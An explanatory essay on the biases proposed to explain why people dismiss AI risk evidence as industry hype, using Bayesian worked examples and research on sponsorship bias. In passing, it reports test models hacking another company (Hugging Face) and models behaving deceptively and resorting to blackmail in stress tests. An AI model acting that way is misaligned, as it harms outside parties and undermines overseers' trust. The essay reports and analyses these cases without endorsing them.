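# Cognitive biases proposed to explain dismissing AI risk evidence as industry hype

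## What is being dismissed, and what makes a dismissal a bias

Much of the evidence that artificial intelligence may be dangerous comes from the companies that build it. Some people dismiss this evidence as industry hype, meaning claims by AI companies or their staff that overstate what their systems can do, whether good or bad. The cognitive biases proposed to explain this reaction include guilt by association (rejecting a claim because disliked or distrusted people also hold it), a backlash against earlier hype, and cynicism that suits the person who holds it. Psychologists have measured some of these in experiments, but others are names for errors of argument, or phrases that sound like psychology and have little research behind them.

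A dismissal can also be correct. Sellers do exaggerate, and it is reasonable to trust a source with a stake in the matter less than a neutral one. Before calling a dismissal biased, one has to establish what the person dismissed and whether they discounted it more than the source warranted.

### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, and that he accused both of caring more about beating competitors than about safety. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left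 two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, quoted his personal estimate of a more than 10% chance within the next decade. Both men were talking about future systems. International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* that Coxon told CNN current models carry no risk of extinction. Financial Express noted in *‘AI could kill all humans’* that Hubinger called the risk from today's models low and that his figure was not Anthropic's.

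Some critics answered that such warnings are marketing. Richard Seymour argued this in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), using the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". On this view, a machine that could end humanity also sounds worth a huge investment. Seymour said he had no doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believed what they said, but he objected to whose interests the warning serves. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise urged readers not to treat the industry as the most trustworthy source on where its technology is going.

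Other critics said Coxon had offered no evidence. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called Coxon's post "vague, with no proof", and quoted the journalist Ian Krietzberg's observation that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company. But Forlini also gave Coxon credit for leaving his equity behind and wanted to hear more from insiders, so she was requesting evidence rather than refusing it.

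Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* described a cruder reply, from mostly left-leaning critics who were "reflexively saying, I don't buy it". The writer considered scepticism towards AI companies very reasonable but thought this reply came too easily, which is a matter of judgement.

### Opinions, forecasts and risk findings

The exchange mixed different kinds of statement, and a reader can reject one kind while accepting the rest.

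Coxon's charge that neither company is acting responsibly is an opinion, while his report of what colleagues fear is testimony about other people's opinions. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of AI companies' claims, thought this testimony was the most important part of the thread (Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). He accepted that someone who had spent about three years inside the two laboratories could say what people there think, and he counted Hubinger's reply as corroboration. He did not accept that these people know much about the world outside their technical field, including how a war between humans and machines would go. Coxon's testimony is good evidence about beliefs inside the companies, but indirect evidence about the machines.

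Hubinger's 10% is a forecast that no outcome will settle for years, so a reader can judge it only by the reasoning behind it and the forecaster's record. The newsletter Big Technology called such numbers guesswork that a percentage sign makes look mathematical. That is slightly unfair, since a percentage is also a way of saying how strongly someone believes something. But nobody has a record of successful extinction forecasts, so a reader can reasonably give the number little weight.

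A risk finding is a reported result or observation that bears on whether AI systems are dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing in an isolated environment had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic's researchers have reported models that behaved deceptively in stress tests and resorted to blackmail in simulated settings. Outsiders can in principle check such reports now by reading the logs, asking the victim or rerunning the test. A finding may still prove weak or mean less than its headline suggests. The Hugging Face break-in happened to a real company, but controlled tests, as Financial Express pointed out, do not show that today's systems pose an immediate threat of extinction.

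Some of the sceptics separated the findings from their interpretation. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* accepts the finding about the Hugging Face breach, calling it "extremely bad" and blaming the poor state of computer security. But it rejects the idea that a language model can decide to wipe out humanity, because in its author's view such a model has no mind.

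*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, is a less clear-cut case. Jones lists loss of control among the industry's warnings and says that none of them has come true, which is hard to reconcile with the events of July. A few paragraphs later, he describes rogue AI attacking critical infrastructure as a serious risk. A reader who remembered only the first statement would be treating a poor forecasting record as evidence against a finding.

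Coxon's post contained opinions and a forecast, but no new finding about risk. Someone who dismissed it for lack of proof therefore rejected an insider's testimony, perhaps too quickly, but did not reject a test result or an incident. To support the claim that distrust of hype blinds people to evidence, one would need a case where they rejected something like a test result or an incident.

### From hype to rejection

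The usual account of how hype produces disbelief contains four separate claims:

1. The industry has exaggerated.
2. The person distrusts the industry for that reason.
3. The distrust lowers the person's belief in a particular risk finding.
4. The person's belief falls further than it should.

Comparing the industry's past claims with what happened shows whether it has exaggerated. Jones cites Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would disappear within two years, Elon Musk's promise of a man on Mars within ten years, and Mark Zuckerberg's plans for life in the metaverse. These are fair criticisms of technology executives' predictions, but they are only loosely relevant to whether an AI company has described a safety test accurately. It would be more useful to compare AI companies' earlier reports of danger with what outsiders later found.

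A person's reason for distrust is a fact about that person, and it may be something other than suspected hype. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, noted that the public backlash against AI had centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. They added that when laboratories warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars speeding up development, critics hear either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing. A charge of hypocrisy rests on what a company does, so it would stand even if the company had never exaggerated anything.

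An outside observer can easily misjudge whether distrust is what lowered someone's belief. Seymour thinks the warnings serve the companies, but he also argues in Jacobin that a language model is a fixed function with no goals of its own, so stories about machines acquiring hidden goals mistake a description of behaviour for its cause. If that argument is what persuades him, he would disbelieve the extinction story whoever told it. Even if the argument is wrong, it addresses the merits of the claim rather than its source. Experimenters test for distrust by showing different groups the same report under different names. Readers can check their own reactions by asking what they would have made of the report had it come from a university, or from a regulator unsympathetic to the company.

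That leaves the size of the fall in belief, and here one needs a standard. The *warranted discount* is the reduction in belief that a source's interests and record justify. *Over-discounting* is believing a source less than the warranted discount allows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain finding would merit 70% confidence coming from a neutral laboratory, and that the company's stake in the matter brings this down to 50%. A reader who arrives at 50% distrusts the industry, believes the finding less because of it, and has made no mistake. A reader who arrives at 10% has over-discounted. The first three claims in the list are true of both readers. Only the fourth tells them apart, and only the fourth makes a dismissal a bias. (A reader who stays at 70% has also made a mistake, in the other direction.)

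### Bias, heuristic and fallacy

Discussions of AI hype use these words almost interchangeably, and they mean different things.

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from some standard of correct reasoning. "Systematic" means that the errors lean the same way across people or occasions and do not cancel out, so a single misjudged report is not a bias. After an election, for example, many people remember having been surer of the result than they were, which psychologists call hindsight bias. They can measure it by comparing the memory with a prediction that the same person wrote down beforehand.

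A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort by leaving out some information, such as choosing the fuller of two restaurants in a strange town. The rule sometimes fails, but reading every review would take more effort than avoiding a poor dinner is worth. Kunda (1990), a much-cited review of research on motivated reasoning, discussed work in which people choose a strategy by trading effort against accuracy. One example was a 1979 experiment in which researchers gave some subjects a stronger reason to be accurate, by telling them that the task was highly important or leading them to expect to defend their judgements before their peers. Kunda thought the experiment gave the idea some support.

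"Discount what a company says about its own product" is usually a good heuristic. It produces a bias when people apply it where it fails, for instance by discounting an independently checked test result as heavily as an advertisement.

An informal fallacy is an argument that fails because of its content rather than its logical form. For example, "My doctor smokes, so she must be wrong that smoking is bad for me" fails because her habit has no bearing on what tobacco does to lungs.

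Logicians identify fallacies by examining arguments, so they can define guilt by association without observing anyone. Experiments are needed to find out how many people reason that way, how much it changes their beliefs, and whether they merely say such things after making up their minds on other grounds. The fact that a logic textbook names the fallacy is therefore not evidence that people commit it.

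Some arguments that resemble fallacies are not fallacies. If a patient has only a doctor's word that a new pill works, the doctor's fee from the manufacturer is relevant to whether the patient should believe it. A company's financial interest is relevant in the same way when no outsider has checked its test result.

### Two labels without a literature

"Hype-cycle backlash" and "motivated cynicism" seem to be descriptions rather than the established psychological effects they sound like. This judgment rests mainly on the absence of studies under those names, which is thin evidence, since some little-read paper may use either phrase.

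The hype cycle is a chart that the consultancy Gartner publishes to help firms decide when to adopt a technology. It traces how expectations across a market rise, collapse and partly recover, and does not measure how an individual treats a piece of evidence. *Hype backlash*, meaning the rejection of later claims about a technology because earlier claims about it proved inflated, is a reasonable hypothesis that still needs its own test. The closest experimental work may be in consumer research. *The 'best ever' marketing strategy?* (2007) reports that a team under Vanessa Patrick at the University of Georgia found that people notice when they feel worse than they expected to, but not when they feel better. Too much hype can therefore hurt the company that spreads it. But this finding concerns disappointment with a product, not disbelief in a later claim about danger.

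*Toward a social psychology of cynicism* (2022) defines cynicism as the attitude that people are primarily motivated by self-interest. The word "motivated" adds a claim about causes, so *motivated cynicism* would mean assuming bad motives in a source because it is convenient. For example, a person who wants to keep using a chatbot without worrying may find it convenient to believe that the warnings are a sales trick.

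Researchers have studied some neighbouring ideas:

- Attributional cynicism is a term that *The tainted altruism effect* credits to Critcher and Dunning. It refers to people's tendency to judge seemingly selfless acts as more selfish than Bayesian reasoning warrants, that is, more selfish than the rules of probability for revising beliefs would support. The definition includes a standard, which is what a claim of bias needs, but it does not mention convenience.
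- Strategic cynicism comes closer. In the first study of *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, a player can take money from an opponent to prevent the opponent from causing harm later. The hypothesis is that players will talk themselves into believing in the opponent's ill intentions, so as to excuse the taking. The researchers therefore asked neutral third parties for their beliefs as well as the players. That is a sensible design, because only the players have anything to excuse. It is also a long way from someone reading a technical report about an AI system.
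- *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* starts from the proposal that threats to needs such as belonging, understanding and control play a part when people call a messenger a hypocrite.

Motivated reasoning underlies all of these and has a far larger literature. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, define it as people being more likely to reach conclusions they want to reach, and they treat several questions about it as still open. Evidence for motivated reasoning in general makes motivated cynicism somewhat more plausible, but it does not show that people who call AI warnings marketing are engaging in it.

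### Four questions for every label

The same questions apply to every candidate, whether its name is old or newly coined:

1. Has anyone shown the effect in experiments?
2. Has anyone shown it for scientific findings or findings about risk?
3. Has anyone shown it for AI risk?
4. Does the effect exceed the warranted discount?

Evidence for a bias label can answer the early questions but not the last one, which is whether the source or the conclusion affected belief too much. Most experiments compare groups, and a difference between groups shows only that there was an effect.

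*Morally offensive scientific findings* (Clark, 2026) describes five experiments in which 7,040 participants read abstracts that were identical except for how morally desirable the conclusion was. Participants who took offence were more likely to dismiss the writing as incomprehensible and to deny that the research question was empirical. The experiments show this effect for scientific findings, and applying it to AI risk is an extrapolation. The complaint about incomprehensible writing is hard to defend as caution, because the wording was otherwise the same. Simple disbelief would be easier to defend, because a reader who already had good grounds for doubting a conclusion is entitled to ask for more evidence before accepting it, even if the reader also dislikes the conclusion.

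## Work out how much doubt the source deserves

To show that someone has discounted a report too much, we need to estimate how much discount it deserves. We can do this with Bayes' rule, the probability rule for revising beliefs. It multiplies the odds that the claim was true before the report by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A report that is equally probable in both cases has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change how likely anyone thinks the claim is.

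Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show how to include doubts about the source. A listener who is unsure whether a source is reliable works out how probable the report would be from a reliable source and from an unreliable one, then averages the two according to how likely each is:

P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

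The listener repeats the calculation assuming the claim is false, and divides the first result by the second to get the likelihood ratio.

This requires some idea of how an unreliable source behaves. The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, treat an unreliable scientific instrument as a randomiser, which gives a positive reading with some fixed probability regardless of the facts. A company that would announce a danger whatever its tests found is like a randomiser with that probability set high.

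### A worked example

Suppose a company announces that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks. The numbers in this example are invented. Before the announcement, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the model can do this. An honest company would have a 90% chance of making the announcement if the model can do it and a 5% chance if it can't, since honest testers sometimes make mistakes. A company that hypes its products would have a 90% chance of making the announcement whether or not the model can do it.

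If the reader is sure the company is honest, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.05, or 18. Odds of 1 to 4 become 18 to 4, so belief rises from 20% to about 82%. If the reader is sure the company is hyping, the likelihood ratio is 1 and belief stays at 20%.

Most readers are somewhere in between. Suppose this reader thinks the two kinds of company are equally likely. If the capability is real, either kind would make the announcement with probability 0.9. If it is not real, the probability is the average of 0.05 and 0.9, which is 0.475. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.9, and belief rises from 20% to about 32%. The warranted discount is 82% minus 32%, or 50 percentage points.

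Now suppose that an outside laboratory tests the model and also finds the capability. This is *independent evidence*, meaning evidence produced and checked by people who do not share the distrusted source's interest. If the outside test has a likelihood ratio of 8, belief rises from 32% to about 79%. The same calculation for other levels of suspicion gives these figures:

| Chance that the company is hyping | Belief after its report | Belief after the outside test as well |
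|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 97% |
| 10% | 63% | 93% |
| 50% | 32% | 79% |
| 75% | 25% | 72% |
| 100% | 20% | 67% |

Even a 10% chance that the company is hyping lowers belief in the danger from 82% to 63%. Honest companies rarely announce a danger that isn't there, so a few hyping ones would account for most of the false announcements. But suspicion of the company does not weaken the outside test, so a reader who is certain of hype should still reach 67% after seeing its result. A reader who stays at 20% needs some objection to the test itself.

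A more impressive test by the company would not help much. Even if the honest company's tests never made a mistake, the reader who gives even chances would still reach only about 35%. Hahn and colleagues show more generally that evidence from a partly reliable source can move belief only so far, however strong it is. They also found that people's judgements broadly follow this pattern. They asked 97 sixth-form students in Wales how convinced someone should be by claims such as that a new drug is safe, based on either one experiment or fifty, reported in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Both the source and the amount of evidence mattered, and strong evidence from a reliable source earned especially high ratings.

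The announcement should also change the reader's opinion of the company. An honest company would make this announcement only 22% of the time, given how unlikely the capability seemed beforehand, whereas a hyping company would make it 90% of the time. The chance that this company is hyping therefore rises from 50% to about 80%.

The 32% figure already accounts for this new suspicion, so a reader who lowers it further because the company now looks dishonest counts the suspicion twice. The suspicion applies instead to the company's next announcement. If that announcement concerned an unrelated capability, it would raise a starting belief of 20% to only about 23%. If the outside laboratory confirmed the company's claim, the chance that the company is hyping would fall to about 59%.

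How much the company's reputation suffers depends on what the reader believed beforehand. Someone who already thought the capability 80% likely would put the chance of hype at only 55%. Two readers can therefore see the same announcement, reason correctly, and disagree more than before about whether the company is honest.

People seem to judge sources this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people to rate speakers' reliability from 0 to 10, before and after hearing their claims. Unexpected claims lowered the ratings by about 1.1 points on average, but a repeat with 79 people recruited online was inconclusive on this. Expected claims raised the ratings both times. An experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also supported Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their trust in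 a source. Collins and colleagues warn that the habit can drive groups apart, because each side rates the other as less reliable for saying unexpected things before anyone has shown those things to be false.

### A worthless report is not evidence of the opposite

The reader's belief in the example never falls below the original 20%, however suspicious the reader becomes. A worthless source's report can be ignored, but it isn't evidence for the opposite, just as a stopped clock pointing to noon is no reason to think it isn't noon.

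Bovens and Hartmann show that a second positive report from the same doubtful instrument, about a different consequence of the same hypothesis, can lower belief in the hypothesis. In their model, belief remains higher than it was before either report. The drop happens when the instrument was probably unreliable to start with, an unreliable one would usually give positive readings, and each test is weak. The second report then mostly convinces the observer that the instrument gives positive readings regardless of the truth.

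In practice people often go further and treat an unreliable speaker's word as evidence against the claim. In another experiment, Collins and colleagues had 99 people rate how convincing a claim was, again from 0 to 10, and then re-rate it after learning who had made it. For example, some participants were told that a clinical nurse specialist had called valium one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and others that a drug addict had. Reliable speakers raised the ratings by 1.8 points on average, while unreliable ones lowered them by 0.7. In a repeat with 79 people, unreliable speakers lowered them by 1.7.

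Whether this was an error depends on what they assumed about the speakers. Collins and colleagues note that a rival model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, allows a source to be "anti-reliable", or wrong more often than chance. They leave open which model is the better guide to how people should reason. A report from an anti-reliable source is evidence against its claim. Suppose the company in the example would announce the capability with probability 0.6 if it were real and 0.9 if it were not. Its announcement should then reduce belief from 20% to about 14%. But a critic would have to explain why the company is more likely to announce a danger when there isn't one. Greed alone does not explain this, because a greedy company would have at least as much reason to announce a real danger. The critic might argue that the company hides real dangers for fear of lawsuits and invents others for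 publicity, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

The other exception is a source that withholds results selectively. Suppose a company runs ten separate tests for danger, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and publishes only the alarming results. Even if nothing is wrong with the model, there is about a 40% chance that at least one test will raise an alarm. Even without any faking, the published result is much weaker evidence than it looks, so the reader needs to know how many tests the company ran. Selection can even turn a report into evidence against its own conclusion. A reference that praises an applicant only for punctuality counts against the applicant, because the referee would have mentioned something better if there had been anything. Likewise, if a company is eager to publish alarming results but can produce only a weak one, it probably has nothing stronger.

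*Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes how sponsors can influence the reporting of food science. A sponsor may leave unfavourable data out of the abstract or press release, or delay a disappointing paper, and some contracts let it veto publication. Katan thought there were signs of all these practices but few hard figures.

### How much sponsors distort results in medicine and nutrition

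The 50% chance of hype in the example was made up. Nobody has comparable figures for AI companies' safety reports, but researchers in other fields have measured how results vary with who funds the research.

The best-known work is a review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The 2012 version combined 48 earlier studies and found that industry-funded trials were 1.32 times as likely as others to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that sponsored studies were also less likely to find harms. A 2017 update drew on 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, and *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of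 Medical Science* describes its results as the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews.

One likely reason for the gap was that sponsored papers drew conclusions their data did not justify. The two groups of trials were otherwise alike, including in the risk of bias in their methods. This suggests that a sceptical reader should look at the results of an interested party's study before rejecting it, because the conclusion may be its least reliable part.

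The gap looks larger in research on drinks. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles about soft drinks, juice and milk. The people who classified the conclusions did not know who funded each study, and the person who classified the sponsors did not know the conclusions. Among studies that tested a drink on people or human tissue, none of those funded entirely by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 37% of those without industry funding. Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.6 times as high with industry funding, but the sample was small and the confidence interval runs from 1.27 to 45.73.

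Some of this difference may have innocent causes. Katan points out that five of the papers were about food poisoning outbreaks, research that nobody had asked industry to fund, and that companies naturally pay for studies of products they expect to do well. Results in other fields are mixed. Of 11 studies of surgery listed in *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, five found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* found more statistically significant results in unfunded studies than in industry-funded ones.

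Applying these figures to the worked example gives only rough estimates. If one company in ten were hyping, the companies as a group would announce the capability about 1.3 times as often as honest ones alone, which is roughly the gap in the Cochrane review. A reader who distrusted AI companies as much as that review justifies distrusting drug companies would therefore put the probability that the announcement is true at about 62%, not 32%. The figure from the drinks study implies much more distrust and a probability of about 26%, but its confidence interval allows anything from the original 20% to 68%.

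There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to AI. Regulators can demand the data from drug companies' trials, so an AI company evaluating its own work may deserve more suspicion. More basically, the sponsors in medicine and nutrition mostly gained from reassuring results. Lesser and colleagues considered that a sponsor might want bad news about a rival's product, and found one such article, whose unfavourable conclusion suited its sponsor. The distortion therefore follows the sponsor's interest, so readers need to know whether an AI company gains from alarm or from reassurance before they discount its warning.

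### Whether talk of danger pays

Those who think the warnings pay point first to investment, as Seymour did. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering enormous stock market flotations, and that the warnings help to sell the technology, "intentional or not". Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, and his argument gives a reason to discount the warnings but no reason to think they are false.

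The computer scientist Cal Newport is angrier. In *Dear AI Companies*, he calls AI companies' warnings about their technology "doom trolling" and compares them to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, but that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop work at once, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for the benefit of shareholders. This moral argument has force, although it overlooks companies that believe the danger is real but think worse people would build the technology if they stopped. It provides little evidence about whether the danger exists, since companies can behave badly and still be right about the risk.

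Critics also charge that talk of extinction distracts governments from present harms and wins AI companies gentler rules. Kayser-Bril (2026) observes in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that policymakers used to mean discrimination and other documented problems when they spoke of AI risks. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the industry's language about extinction and praised the voluntary rules companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in 2024 in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, citing wrongful arrests and discrimination in housing and health care as the harms that deserve attention.

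The order of events in Brussels does not show that the warnings caused the weakening. But sponsors do steer attention in other fields. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of research projects funded by the food industry, in which 40% of the projects looked at lack of exercise as a health risk and only 10% looked at highly processed food. Lack of exercise is bad for people, so a claim can distract from other risks and still be true. Even if this charge is correct, it affects how much attention the warnings deserve but doesn't show whether they are accurate.

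On the other hand, a government persuaded that a product could kill everyone might restrict or ban it. The companies have not acted as if they would welcome that. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety requirements, and the governor vetoed it. Critics can reply that this fits their claim that the companies want the prestige of making something dangerous without the rules. But the opposition does show that the companies think strict rules would hurt them, which makes warnings risky for them.

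Kayser-Bril notes that tobacco companies met evidence of harm by sowing doubt, and that the nuclear industry always played down its risks. He concludes that AI companies have found a radically new strategy. One could equally conclude that alarm is usually bad for business, and that something besides strategy explains why AI companies raise it. Newport's Ford comparison has the same weakness. It sounds absurd because no carmaker would expect to profit from such an announcement.

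Rival companies have also played down the danger. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. In 2023 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, compared the technology to a microwave oven. If alarm reliably sold AI, more companies would probably use it. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that warnings are marketing, because companies sell to different customers, and a firm known for caution may profit from a message that would hurt a firm known for social media.

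The warnings are also older than the companies. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online supplement to a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, says that its authors warned Sam Altman and Elon Musk against founding OpenAI. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. So the companies did not invent the idea to sell chatbots, though they may have found it useful since.

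According to the same supplement, Altman did not mention this threat when he testified to Congress in 2023, and instead spoke about privacy, disinformation and other lesser concerns. That would suggest he thought alarm was unhelpful in front of people who could regulate him. Hanna and Bender, however, took his remark in a congressional hearing that AI could go "quite wrong" as an allusion to extinction, and saw it as hype rather than reticence.

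Neither side has shown that talking about AI's dangers generally helps or hurts these companies. The effect probably differs from one statement to another. Predicting that future AI will be powerful enough to end civilisation carries little risk for a company and makes its product look powerful. Reporting that its current models have broken into another firm's systems, as OpenAI did in July 2026, exposes it to lawsuits and investigations, although it also advertises what the models can do. It helps to ask what the company stood to gain or lose by publishing the particular report.

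### When a source speaks against its own interest

People give extra credit to a speaker who seems to be arguing against their own interests. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams tested this in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), using statements they attributed to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded few people when he argued for weaker law enforcement, which would have benefited him, but he was much more persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement.

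In *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Eagly, Wood and Chaiken had participants read a speech in favour of protecting the environment and told them about the speaker's background and audience. When this information suggested that he would take the opposite view, for example because he had ties to business, participants tended to conclude that he said it because the facts supported it, and the speech persuaded them more. This reasoning is sound if they were right about the speaker's interests.

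The result of the worked example depends heavily on that judgement. Suppose instead that the suspect kind of company suppresses bad news to reassure the public. It would announce the dangerous capability with probability 0.3 if the capability were real and 0.01 if it were not. The honest kind behaves as before, and the reader still considers the two kinds equally likely. The announcement now has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises belief to about 83%. That is slightly above the 82% it would reach if the company were known to be honest, whereas in the original example doubt about the company lowered belief by 50 points.

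A company's silence is weaker evidence of safety if the company might be suppressing bad news. If a company known to be honest made no announcement, belief in the capability should fall from 20% to about 3%. If the company might be suppressing bad news, belief should fall only to about 9%. Thinking that AI companies profit by hiding danger is therefore a reason to distrust their reassurances, but not their warnings. Someone who dismisses both has to explain, case by case, how a company could gain from both hiding and exaggerating danger. It might, for example, gain by exaggerating distant dangers and concealing present ones.

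Individual employees have their own interests. Coxon resigned before his Anthropic equity vested, which makes it less likely that he was trying to raise the value of the company's shares. But he could still have wanted attention or been sincerely mistaken.

### People often discount interested advice too little

Some of the best-known research on advisers with a conflict of interest found that people are usually too trusting of them, though the argument so far might suggest that people are usually too suspicious.

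In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with advice from someone who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was too high. The second group gave inflated advice, and the people they advised did not lower their estimates enough to make up for it. When people were told about the conflict of interest, the advisers exaggerated further, and people discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset the added exaggeration.

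Malmendier and Shanthikumar found something similar in real markets, in *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?* (2007). Stock analysts tend to be too favourable, especially when their bank has helped the company they are rating sell its shares. Large investors allowed for this and treated a recommendation to hold a stock as a reason to sell. Small investors took recommendations much more literally, and did not discount those from analysts with the most obvious conflicts of interest.

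These people had money at stake and still trusted advisers with a conflict of interest too much. Someone who distrusts AI companies is therefore not necessarily too suspicious, and may only be allowing for a bias that others neglect. But the studies used fairly neutral subjects, a jar of coins and a stock recommendation, and most participants had no prior quarrel with the adviser. People who already dislike a source may behave quite differently.

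## Check for rejection because of who is speaking

Many people who dismiss AI warnings already dislike AI companies, and they may reject a report only because an AI company made it. This kind of rejection has been labeled the genetic fallacy, the ad hominem argument, guilt by association and reactive devaluation. People use these labels loosely, but the labels lead to different predictions, especially about how people will respond to a researcher who agrees with an AI company or has worked with one.

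### What each label predicts

The *genetic fallacy* (from "genesis") is judging a claim by its origin while ignoring the reasons for it. Someone who commits it would reject a company's report that its model can break into networks, even after the company published logs that anyone could check. If a university then ran its own test and got the same result, we would expect that person to accept it because it has a different origin.

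An *ad hominem* argument attacks a claim by attacking the person who makes it. If such arguments work, people will believe a company's finding less when someone mentions the company's greed, even if they have seen good evidence for the finding. To use the argument against an outside researcher, a critic needs something to say about that researcher, such as that they took a consulting fee, and some critics invent a link to the industry. David Gorski, a surgeon who writes for the blog Science-Based Medicine, coined the term "pharma shill gambit" after defenders of alternative treatments called him a tool of the drug companies for pointing out that the treatments had no basis in science.

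*Guilt by association* is the rejection of a claim because of who else holds it. It predicts that a professor with no ties to the AI industry will lose credibility by agreeing with the industry. For example, a reader might dismiss a university's test result because technology billionaires also say that AI is dangerous. This would be a case of *spillover*, in which distrust of one source lowers belief in evidence from another. Guilt by association makes no separate prediction about a company's own findings, because the company is then the disliked party itself.

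*Reactive devaluation* means rating a proposal lower because an opponent made it. A critic of the industry might welcome a licensing scheme for powerful models if a consumer group suggested it, but oppose the same scheme if OpenAI did. The term applies to risk findings only by analogy, since they are not proposals. The bias should lower a critic's rating of an outside researcher's findings only if the critic sees that researcher as an opponent.

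Each of these reactions can be reasonable. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, note that a scientist's misconduct, conflict of interest or incompetence may be relevant to their claims. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015) likewise analyze ad hominem arguments by asking when it is reasonable to discount testimony. As before, the test is whether people lower their belief more than is warranted.

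### How much a link to the company should count

The earlier invented example can show how much a link matters. A reader who thought the company was as likely to be hyping as not put the probability of the dangerous capability at 32% after the company's announcement, and at 79% after an outside laboratory confirmed it. Suppose the laboratory's test would find the capability 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not, which gives the likelihood ratio of 8 used in that example.

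Suppose the reader now learns that the company pays for some of the laboratory's other work, and thinks there is a one in four chance that the laboratory would confirm the company's claim whatever its test showed. The probability of a confirmation would then be 0.85 if the capability were real (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25) and 0.325 if it were not (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25). The likelihood ratio drops to about 2.6, and belief rises only to about 55%. If the reader instead puts the chance of automatic confirmation at one in twenty, belief rises to about 73%.

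Even a modest suspicion of this kind justifies a large discount, so readers can reasonably ask who paid for an "independent" test. But the suspicion must concern the laboratory's conduct. A laboratory that merely agrees with the company is no more likely to have faked its result, so a reader's belief should still reach 79%. A reader who stays at 32% is assuming the laboratory is certain to side with the company, which requires much stronger evidence than a grant or a shared opinion.

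### Attacking the scientist and attacking the study

Barnes and colleagues tested whether an attack on a scientist does as much damage as an attack on the scientist's work. They gave 439 American students, and then 199 adults from an online panel, scientific claims on invented or obscure topics, so that few people would already have an opinion. Six claims stood alone, and six others each came with a sentence that criticised the study, the scientist or both.

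One claim, attributed to a Dr Martinez, was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some participants then read that his study had no control group. Others read that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's manufacturer for more than eight years, or that his colleagues thought him sloppy. Participants rated how true they thought the claim was on a six-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with the average rating the claim received on its own.

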